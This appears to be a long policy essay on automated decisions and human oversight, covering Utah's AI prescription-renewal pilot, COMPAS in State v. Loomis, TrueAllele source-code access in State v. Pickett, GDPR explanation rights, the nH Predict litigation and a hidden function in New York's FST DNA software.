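Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarizes the first five months' results. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97 percent of the time. The software sent the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, who considered 31 percent of these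 referrals overly cautious.

Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend 720 renewals, and about 22 of them would satisfy neither doctor. Once prior review ends, those 22 would normally go straight to the pharmacy. Many might be harmless, since a missing lab result doesn't mean the drug is wrong. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about an important symptom, they might not have known that anything was missing. The state has started an independent review.

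### The doctors' objections

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or rash while renewing a prescription, when a clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

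State officials refused to suspend the pilot, saying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This was a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it doesn't address what happens later.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses a more specific complaint, that the software works without the patient's full medical record. The office replies that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Doctors approve them in batches with limited review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. A strict requirement for full records would also exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic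 encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, and ask those who decline for their reasons.

The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, and the office admits its limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and past records matter most in long-term illness. But the office's case for the softer rule also relies on doctors' review of every renewal, a temporary safeguard. It also relies on the claim that the list excludes drugs needing routine lab monitoring, yet in the same memorandum the office asks for current lab values before the software renews certain blood thinners. The office did propose extra screening questions and scheduled doctor visits for several riskier drugs. The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches.

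Liability was also not clear enough. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. It now tells the public that companies in these pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

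The office also reassures patients that a licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, so someone is accountable. But under the agreement, the state will not discipline a doctor just for being the named prescriber of renewals that the software handled, though the patient can still sue. Sparing the doctor discipline is fair, since she may never have seen the case, but it also means that the patient can learn little from her name about who made the decision.

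### Approvals, releases and emergencies

Doctronic's software can approve a prescription renewal but must pass doubtful cases to a doctor, much as some state laws let software approve insurance coverage but not deny it. This arrangement is safest when an approval is unlikely to hurt anyone. Renewals carry some risk, because a drug that suited a patient last year may harm her now, though she has agreed to take part and can ask for a doctor instead.

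Automatic release from jail exposes other people to a risk they have not agreed to. Even so, Kentucky has a program that releases some people with low risk scores before they see a judge, if they are charged with minor, nonviolent offenses. This is easier to defend than automatic detention because the defendant avoids a night in jail, officials can count later arrests and missed hearings, and a court can still deal with someone who fails to appear. The case for automatic release is weaker when the crime a released person might commit is more serious.

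Another reason to let a machine decide is that waiting for a person in an emergency can be dangerous. An automated external defibrillator analyzes the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and decides whether to give a shock. Some models require a bystander to press a button, while others deliver the shock automatically. Without treatment, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percent a minute, so waiting three minutes for a cardiologist would reduce it by a fifth to a quarter.

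The earlier test for whether review helps can include this cost. With e, c and s defined as before, and D as the average harm caused by waiting for the reviewer, review is worthwhile only if

e × c × (harm of each error she corrects) > (1 − e) × s × (harm of each error she introduces) + D

For the defibrillator, D is so large that even a perfect reviewer would do more harm than good. For a prescription renewal, D is close to zero if the patient has a week of pills left, but not if she ran out yesterday and cannot get an appointment for a month. Sentencing is almost never this urgent.

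### Fixed penalties

A fixed penalty is the closest thing to an automatic sentence. For example, a camera measures a car's speed, and the law sets the fine. A 2022 statute for England and Wales goes further by allowing automatic online convictions for certain minor offenses not punishable by prison. The accused must plead guilty and choose the online procedure, and then receives a preset penalty with no magistrate involved.

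In both cases, people decided how much punishment the offense deserved before the computer was involved. The software applies a rule and doesn't have to weigh remorse or guess whether the offender is dangerous. The stakes are low, and anyone who wants a hearing can have one. (A defendant who doesn't understand the charge may plead guilty just to get it over with, so even this choice needs clear information.)

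When legislators extend the method to serious crimes through mandatory prison terms, judges can no longer show mercy. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a mandatory life sentence without parole for possessing more than 650 grams of cocaine. A computer could have imposed that sentence as accurately as a judge because the law left the judge no choice, but that is hardly a reason to automate such sentences.

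### Tests for an exception

These cases suggest six tests that a legislature could apply before it drops human review of individual decisions:

| Test | Eye screening | Utah renewals | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the task narrow? | One disease, two results | Renewals only, but many drugs | No, circumstances vary without limit |
| Can anyone measure the right answer? | Yes, specialists can grade the same eye | Partly, since harm may appear months later | No later event reveals it |
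| Can someone reverse the outcome? | Usually, at the next exam | Often, but not after a serious bleed | Nobody can give back the time served |
| Is there a quick route to a human? | Yes, a referral or a separate appointment | Yes, on request | An appeal may take months |
| Is someone clearly liable? | The developer has accepted liability | The company, though its terms once denied it | Judges are generally immune from damages |
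| Can audits continue? | Yes, by regrading a sample of images | Yes, through reports and sampled reviews | For consistency, but not for correctness |

Some of the tests are more useful than others. If a decision has no measurable answer, nobody can tell whether the machine makes fewer mistakes than a person, and an auditor has little to check. That alone should rule out automated sentencing, except under rules like those for speeding fines. It also counts against automated denials of insurance coverage, which are similarly hard to check.

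Even an irreversible decision can sometimes be left to a machine. A defibrillator's shock can't be undone and there is no time to consult anyone, but without it the patient will usually die. For ordinary cases, Utah officials have a sensible rule: they are less willing to test software when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

### Whether exceptions spread

Critics worry that an exception granted for an easy case will soon cover harder ones. Michelle Mello of Stanford calls this "scope creep", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. She is concerned that once an AI system is in use, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first received.

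Utah's experience gives her view some support. Seven months in, Doctronic was still in its first stage, so the state had no results from renewals issued without prior review. Yet by October, the state had allowed Nolla Health's software to write first-time prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor checks these prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor checks them weekly after they are issued, and after that checks at least 10 percent each month. Utah also approved prescription refills by August AI and pelvic floor therapy plans made by Expect Fitness's software, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

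The checks may also become less thorough. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10 percent of cases in its second stage, although the original agreement required doctors to review all of them. The state's published list of changes to the agreement does not include this change. Doctronic's founders also hope to add drugs such as injectable diabetes medicines once the system has proved safe.

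Defenders can reply that some of the new exceptions are no riskier than the old one. Nolla can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A first prescription for one of these is probably safer than an automatic renewal of a blood thinner. The state has also learned from the dispute with its medical board. Nolla met the board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Outside evaluators will now review new proposals, as Stevens (2026) also reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

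Refusing every exception also has drawbacks, though they are easy to exaggerate. Doctronic and state officials cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicine as prescribed. But even Doctronic's co-founder attributes only about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, and that share includes patients who cannot afford the drug, whom faster renewals would not help much.

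Eye screening shows that an exception can expand without going beyond the evidence for it. The FDA first authorized the device for adults aged 22 and over, and Wolf and colleagues ran a randomized trial in younger patients instead of assuming that the adult results applied to them. A law could require the same kind of testing for every expansion, and return a product to full human review after any major software change. It could also make exceptions expire. Utah's agreements last 12 months and can be extended at most twice, but a deadline protects patients only if officials will let a popular program end when the evidence is still lacking.

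## What can defendants, patients and hospitals find out about a secret system?

Defendants and patients can often find out what result a system gave and which facts about them it used, but they rarely learn how it reached that result. A Wisconsin court upheld a sentence even though the defendant could not find this out, while a New Jersey court ordered prosecutors to hand over the source code of a DNA program. People in the European Union have a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, though not to the algorithm itself. Hospitals can learn more than their patients, but only if developers tell them or the hospitals test the software themselves.

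### Eric Loomis's sentence

Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. They charged him with five offenses, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but a Wisconsin procedure still allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

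The presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated Loomis high risk on all three scales: pretrial misconduct, general recidivism and violent recidivism. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores as reasons for the sentence anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record on supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in confinement and five under supervision, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

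Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know how COMPAS had compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people lived in Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis argued that the scores violated due process because he could not check their accuracy, because they described a group rather than him, and because they considered his sex.

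In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments, though it agreed that a defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information. Loomis compared the secret weights to a report in a 1977 case from Florida. The U.S. Supreme Court had found a violation of due process in that case because a judge imposed a death sentence partly on the basis of the report, which the defense never saw. The Wisconsin justices replied that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge. His report also listed 21 questions with the answers, such as 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts about him showed the scores to be mistaken.

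### What he could not check

Correct answers do not guarantee a correct score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool adds 2 points for each arrest and 3 for each return to custody, and rates anyone with 50 points or more as high risk. A man with 12 arrests and 5 returns gets

2 × 12 + 3 × 5 = 39

and is not high risk. If a programmer types 5 instead of 2 as the weight for arrests, he gets

5 × 12 + 3 × 5 = 75

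and is high risk. Both of his answers are still right, so he could study the report all day without finding the mistake. The same would be true if the developer had made no typing error but had estimated the weights from people who were very different from him.

Raising other facts does not help a defendant much either. He can tell the judge that he has a steady job, but he may not know whether the tool already counted the job, and the judge cannot tell how much to lower the score.

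Because COMPAS was secret, even the lawyers were unsure how it used sex. Loomis contended that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Northpointe's published material supports the state's account for the violence scale, since the formula has no term for sex but the comparison groups differ by sex. The justices decided that taking account of sex made COMPAS more accurate, without establishing how the tool used it.

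Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". At oral argument, the justices repeatedly asked how it worked, and the lawyers had few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but the court refused without giving a reason. The company had a financial interest in the case, but Abrahamson pointed out that the court could have taken that into account when it read the brief.

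The best defense of the ruling is that nobody needs the weights to find out whether COMPAS works, because a researcher can compare the scores with later arrests. Earlier studies of this kind had mixed results. A 2012 study in New York found the recidivism scale satisfactorily accurate. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners, while a study three years later found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not yet completed a study of its own population. This was arguably a more serious problem than the secret weights, because a local study would have shown how well the scores predicted reoffending in Wisconsin, and the state could have done one without Northpointe's secrets.

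### The limits the court imposed

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores only within limits. A judge may not use them to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether he can be supervised safely in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The presentence report must also give the judge four warnings about accuracy:

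- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to avoid revealing how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Agencies must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.

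The written notice must also include warnings that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that COMPAS was designed for corrections departments, not for sentencing. The justices expected the state to update these warnings as new research appeared.

The warnings are accurate but hard to act on. A judge who reads that the weights are secret still does not know whether the score is too high or too low, so she can only trust it a little less.

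The limits are also less strict than they seem. The court permits judges to use scores to help divert low-risk offenders from prison and assess whether someone can live safely in the community. For a defendant who might get either probation or prison, these uses are very close to using the score to decide whether he goes to prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. It is hard for an outsider to tell which a judge has done. Loomis's judge named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, but when he later denied Loomis a new sentencing hearing, he said the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. The justices believed him and concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight.

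### The case against a trade secret privilege

A privilege lets someone withhold relevant evidence, as a lawyer can withhold what a client told her in confidence. Developers have claimed a similar privilege for trade secrets in criminal cases. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that courts should not recognize it. In her view, the privilege lacks the historical basis that judges assume, it harms defendants, and developers do not need it. She also argues that it protects trade secrets more than trade secret law itself does.

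Trade secret law exists mainly to stop competitors from taking a company's work. A defendant who wants to check a risk score is not planning to sell a rival product, and a judge can forbid his expert to share what she learns. If the developer can refuse disclosure even under such an order, the privilege also protects it from embarrassment.

Civil courts have been less deferential to claims of secrecy. *Elevating Corporate Profits Over Individual Liberty*, an essay in the Houston Law Review, compares criminal cases with patent lawsuits, in which courts have generally limited such claims. The two sides in a patent lawsuit are often competitors, so disclosure is more dangerous than in a criminal case. If a judge can trust one company's expert with another company's code, it is hard to see why she could not trust a defendant's expert. A defendant may have less money to lose than a company if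 the expert leaks the code, but that is a reason to choose the expert carefully and punish leaks, not to refuse access.

In *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases*, Samuelson (2017) reviews Wexler's article favorably and points out that judges created the privilege in most states, so judges can correct it. Legislatures can also abolish it by statute.

Wexler's proposal would not have been enough to help Loomis. He wanted a new sentence without the scores, which a confidential look at the weights would not have given him, and the justices decided his case on due process rather than privilege. Without a privilege, a developer has one less reason to withhold evidence, but the defendant still needs a right to demand it. He is more likely to have that right before trial, when prosecutors still have to prove their case, than at sentencing.

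### DNA software in New Jersey

Corey Pickett did ask to see the secret material. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a group of people, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers chased and arrested Pickett and another man. Police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's path. Ordinary DNA analysis identified Pickett as the main source of the DNA in two samples from the mask, but the samples from the guns did not meet the criteria for that method. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company whose program, TrueAllele, identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on the revolver.

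TrueAllele analyzes samples that contain very little DNA or a mixture from several people. It reports a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed) ÷ (probability of the same data if an unrelated person did)

A ratio of one million means the data are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unrelated person did. To calculate it, the program has to allow for DNA fragments that are missing, overlap, or came from contamination. Its programmers decided how to do this, and different choices can produce different ratios from the same sample.

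Before a jury could hear these results, a judge had to decide whether scientists generally accepted the method. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified in its favor. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code so their expert, Nathaniel Adams, could test whether the program did what Perlin claimed.

Cybergenetics offered to let Adams inspect the code on a computer it supplied, while someone watched him, and take notes by hand. He would be automatically liable for $1 million if he broke the agreement. The code has about 170,000 lines, and Perlin himself estimated that a person could read ten lines an hour, so reading all of it would take about eight and a half years of full-time work. Adams also needed to run the code, which the company's terms did not allow. The trial judge denied Pickett's request for fuller access.

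The appeal judges reversed this decision in the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). They held that if prosecutors use an expert who relies on new software of this kind, the defendant may inspect the source code and development records under a protective order. He must first show a particularized need. The trial judge should consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert
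2. how specific the request is
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
4. anything else that is unusual about the case.

Pickett had met this test. The appeal judges left the details of the protective order to the trial judge, but they knew of no other case with terms as rigid as the company's. They thought Pickett's proposal was reasonable. It made willful violations punishable and barred any expert who worked for a competitor.

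One of the appeal judges' reasons was that nobody independent had checked the code. Cybergenetics and police laboratories had carried out 36 validation studies, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those seven. Prosecutors pointed out that eighteen other courts had refused access to the code. The judges were not persuaded, because those courts had largely relied on Perlin's testimony, the same studies and one another's rulings.

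Another reason was that the likelihood ratio for a mixed DNA sample has no true value to check it against, whereas a breathalyzer reading can be checked against a blood test. The judges concluded that examining the code was the closest substitute. This conclusion somewhat undervalues ordinary testing, because researchers can mix DNA from known people and see whether the program wrongly implicates anyone else. Several of the TrueAllele studies used laboratory samples of known composition. Still, a program can pass such tests and contain a fault that affects only unusual samples.

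### Does inspecting the code find mistakes?

The New Jersey judges relied heavily on what had happened with other programs. In an earlier case, the state's supreme court had ordered a breathalyzer manufacturer to disclose its code, and reviewers found significant errors. In New York, a federal judge allowed access to the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program the city had developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. Adams examined it and found that the code did not implement the method described in the validation studies. The city stopped using the program.

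The judges' third example, TrueAllele's competitor STRmix, is weaker. Early in the opinion, they wrote that analysts discovered errors after STRmix's developer had to reveal its code. Much later, they accepted that testing had first revealed these errors. STRmix (2021) maintained in a rebuttal that neither a code review nor a court case had uncovered any of its coding faults. The company is hardly neutral, but the judges' later statement partly supports its claim.

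Less than two weeks after the ruling, the prosecutors asked the judges to reconsider it, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021). They argued that the judges had relied on incorrect information and overlooked competent evidence. The mistake about STRmix does not seem serious enough to change the result, because the breathalyzer and the New York program show that outside reviewers can find faults that a developer missed. The judges decided only that Pickett could look for errors in TrueAllele, without assuming there were any, and left the trial judge to decide whether the program was reliable.

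Pickett won more access than Loomis mainly because prosecutors had to show that the software was reliable before they could use it to prove his guilt. Loomis argued that COMPAS would have failed the equivalent test for expert evidence, but the Wisconsin justices did not consider this because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. A defendant may therefore be able to inspect a program that connects him to a gun, but not one that helps a judge rule out probation. The New Jersey ruling applies to new DNA software at a particular kind of hearing, so it does not automatically cover risk scores, even in New Jersey.

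Some difference may be justified, because officials can check risk scores against later arrests, but no later event can confirm a likelihood ratio. This applies only where officials have made the comparison, and in 2016 Wisconsin had not.

### An explanation instead of the algorithm

The European Union's GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. CK requested the information that the GDPR entitled her to.

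The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, and it gave her a score that suggested she had very good credit, which could not explain why the phone company had turned her down. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency owed her a better explanation. The agency gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided she had already received enough. She went to court again, and a court-appointed expert thought she should get the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the surrounding twelve months so she could check whether hers was consistent.

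In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union required the agency to explain more than it had offered but less than the expert had required. The court held that CK is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. A complex formula alone is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Austrian court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

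An explanation like this would help a defendant. If a clerk had entered the wrong age at first arrest, the defense lawyer could learn, without seeing the system's weights, whether the mistake changed the rating.

Such explanations can also reveal more than a developer might expect. In Northpointe's violence formula, w₂ is the weight on age at first arrest and w₅ is the weight on noncompliance. Suppose the developer says that the defendant would have just reached medium risk if his first arrest had come four years later, or if his noncompliance score had been two points lower. Both changes must reduce his score by the same amount, so

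4 × w₂ = 2 × w₅

and one point of noncompliance counts as much as two years of age. Someone who learned the exact tipping point for every factor could work out all the relative weights. A developer could avoid this by rounding its answers or covering only the most important factors, but it cannot give a precise explanation of a simple formula and keep the formula entirely secret.

### Who decides what stays secret

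If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret. The staff of data protection authorities have a legal duty of secrecy, which reduces the risk to the company.

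This arrangement has an important advantage over the one in Loomis's case, because someone other than the company can check whether its explanation is true. CK could not find out why a good score had led to a refusal, but a court that saw her actual profile could. But she must trust officials who may not understand the material, and the Vienna court needed an expert. The process can also be far too slow for a patient whose insurer is about to stop paying for a nursing home. CK won her first ruling in October 2019, and more than five years later the judges in Luxembourg sent the case back to Vienna.

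The right covers only decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Since the SCHUFA ruling, this includes a score that someone else relies on heavily. But if a doctor considers a score alongside a full examination and makes up her own mind, her patient may not be entitled to this kind of explanation. Criminal courts mostly fall under different rules.

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap, because it applies even when a human took part in the decision. The person affected can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the high-risk system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

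Article 86 lets patients demand an explanation only for decisions involving systems listed in Annex III. The list includes emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare, but not diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient whose scan such software misread could therefore not demand an explanation under this article. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from December 2027, so people may not be able to use the right before then.

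Article 86 also places the duty to explain on the hospital or agency, not the developer. A hospital can explain that the software put a patient in the low-priority group and that a nurse agreed. It may not know why the software did so, and Article 86 does not clearly require it to find out.

### What UnitedHealth must reveal about nH Predict

American patients have no general right of this kind, but they can obtain documents if they sue. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs, who want to represent a nationwide class of patients, are suing UnitedHealth and naviHealth over nH Predict, the length-of-stay algorithm. UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, and the plaintiffs allege that the company used AI instead. The judge found that federal law overrode several of their state-law claims but allowed the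 breach-of-contract claims against UnitedHealth.

On March 9, 2026, in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins decided which documents the insurer had to produce:

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether it was designed to supplant physicians' decisions; the names of its developers | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
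| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth's other employees |
| Oversight | Records of how the company's AI Review Board examined nH Predict; the board's members | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Money | Expected savings on care after hospital stays from buying naviHealth | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |

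UnitedHealth must also identify the employees who helped decide to issue notices ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. The company had said that naming everyone involved would mean naming thousands of people.

Elkins let UnitedHealth withhold the source code because she was not persuaded that it was relevant to the contract claims. She did not rule that it was a trade secret. Her doubt about relevance makes sense, because if the company promised that physicians would decide and let software do it, it broke the promise even if every prediction was accurate. A performance target or an instruction to care coordinators is better evidence of who decided than the source code.

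The order is therefore weak evidence that courts will protect such code in future cases. A patient who claimed that nH Predict systematically underestimated the needs of stroke patients, for example, would have a much better argument for seeing the data and rules. But federal law may prevent many Medicare Advantage patients from bringing a claim that makes those details relevant.

The documents that UnitedHealth must produce may show whether its medical directors were free to depart from nH Predict's predictions, which is the most important question for human oversight. The company calls it a "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage determinations. If the directors were free to depart from the predictions, their evaluations and pay should be consistent with that, and the plaintiffs' lawyers can now find out whether the company penalized those who did. Other patients may not see the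 evidence, because the documents go to the lawyers and not to the public.

The answer will not come soon. In May, Elkins postponed several deadlines through the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to approve the class, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, about four years after it began.

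### What developers tell hospitals

A hospital that buys prediction software can ask questions before it signs the contract, but it may not know what to ask. In December 2023, the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule that addressed this problem for certified electronic health-record software. From January 2025, developers that supplied predictive tools as part of such software had to give users a standard set of facts about each tool, which people in the industry often call a model card. The facts included:

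- what the tool predicts, which patients it is for, and which uses the developer warns against
- what data the developer trained it on and which inputs it uses
- how the developer checked for unfair results
- how well it performed in tests, including tests on outside data
- how often the developer monitors and updates it.

This is much more information than Loomis's judge had, and developers can provide it without disclosing the source code or the weights. A doctor who reads that the developer trained a tool only on adults knows not to trust it for a child. For some items, including outside tests, a developer could state that no information was available, and even that would have been a useful warning about the Epic Sepsis Model.

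The rule had large gaps, however. It gave the information to hospital staff but not to patients. It did not cover an insurer's tool like nH Predict, which is not part of a hospital's health-record software. If a hospital added another company's tool, the health-record developer did not have to supply facts about it that the other company had not provided.

In December 2025, the department proposed removing the model card requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on software developers. Without them, a hospital would have to get the same facts through its contract. A large hospital system can insist on this, but a small rural hospital probably cannot, and it is also less likely to employ someone who can test the software.

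By contrast, Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. This duty will not apply to diagnostic software before August 2028.

A hospital can check the developer's figures without learning any trade secrets. It can record each prediction and what later happened to the patient, then calculate the error rate for its own patients. Researchers exposed the failures of the Epic Sepsis Model this way. However, explaining why a model performs badly, or fixing it, is much easier for someone who can examine how it works internally.

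## What would a limited confidentiality waiver contain, and what would it cost?

A limited confidentiality waiver would specify who may inspect a system, what they may see, how they must protect it and what they may tell others. Developers would have to spend some staff time on it and accept some risk of leaks. Experience with DNA software suggests that developers can manage both, but also that a waiver can be so strict that an expert who finds a fault cannot warn everyone it affects.

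### Voluntary, contractual and compulsory disclosure

Some developers voluntarily let outsiders inspect their software. The developer of STRmix, a DNA program that competes with TrueAllele, shows its source code to defendants' experts who sign a confidentiality agreement. But the developer can change this policy at any time, and a company that suspects its own product is faulty has the least reason to adopt such a policy.

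A court or hospital can instead make the waiver a condition of purchase. This does not work when the developer does not need the customer's business, or when an insurer builds the software for itself. A legislature can compel disclosure in both cases, but that is not really a waiver, because the developer has not agreed to it and may sue.

The proposal that vendors waive secrecy comes from the AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University. *AI Experts Want Government Algorithms to Be Studied Like Environmental Hazards* (Gershgorn, 2018) describes an AI Now report from that spring, which advised vendors who would claim trade secrecy not to bid for government work. In December, *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) recommended that developers of automated decision systems for government waive "any trade secrecy or other legal claim that inhibits full auditing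 and understanding". Public buyers should demand this waiver before signing a contract.

This recommendation is broader than a limited waiver because it does not restrict inspection to named people or make them keep what they learn confidential. Elsewhere, Whittaker and colleagues want outside experts to be able to publish their audits of important systems. However, the recommendation covers only the public sector, so it would apply to COMPAS in a Wisconsin court but not to sepsis software in a private hospital. Medicare Advantage is a mixed case because private insurers run the plans under contract with the federal government, which could presumably write the same demand into those contracts.

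### What Glenn Rodríguez needed to see

What should be disclosed depends on what went wrong, and sometimes the code is not relevant. Rebecca Wexler, the legal scholar who opposes a trade secret privilege, describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Rodríguez had been in prison in New York for 26 years, since he was 16, and had a clean disciplinary record for the last ten. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

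Rodríguez could see the answers behind his score. Question 19 asked whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues", and the evaluator had ticked yes. The weights were secret, so Rodríguez could not tell whether this mattered. He asked other prisoners to show him their results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score had dropped from 8 to 1 after his evaluator changed that answer from yes to no.

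Rodríguez never saw the weights or the code, and a code review would probably not have helped him, because the software may have been working as its developer intended. The problem was an evaluator's opinion, entered as the answer to a yes-or-no question. He found that some prisoners who had been violent within the past two years had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked "no".

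A staff member agreed in writing that September that the answer to question 19 should change, but nobody ran the assessment again. The board granted Rodríguez parole after a hearing in January 2017, with the old score still on file. He needed to see his own answers, a test run with question 19 changed, and someone with a duty to correct the result. A waiver that gave an expert the source code but provided none of these would not have helped him.

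### An undisclosed function in New York

The Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), New York City's DNA analysis program, had a fault that only someone with the code was likely to find. The city's crime lab began using FST on real cases in April 2011, found a mathematical problem almost immediately, and took the program offline to rewrite parts of it. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the lab checked the new version's performance but did not repeat the full validation study or inform the state commission that oversaw the lab.

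When defense experts finally reviewed the code in 2016, they found a function that discarded some of the evidence. FST compared DNA at up to 15 locations, but it ignored a location if the variants found there were so common that their frequencies added up to at least 97 percent in any of four population groups. Such a location is little use for telling most people apart, but it is strong evidence in favor of a suspect who carries none of those variants.

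To see why this matters, recall that a likelihood ratio above 1 points toward the suspect and one below 1 points away from him. FST multiplied the ratios from the separate locations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 14 locations together give a ratio of 50 and the last gives 0.01. The full result is

50 × 0.01 = 0.5

which slightly favors the defendant. If the program drops the last location, it reports 50, which the lab would have described as "moderate" support for the prosecution.

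Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured the effect by running FST with the function switched on and off. They used 439 mixtures of known composition from the lab's validation study, and the function discarded data in 104 of them. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with the DNA of 700 people who had not contributed to them. In five of the 28,000 comparisons, the function turned a correct result into one that implicated an innocent person.

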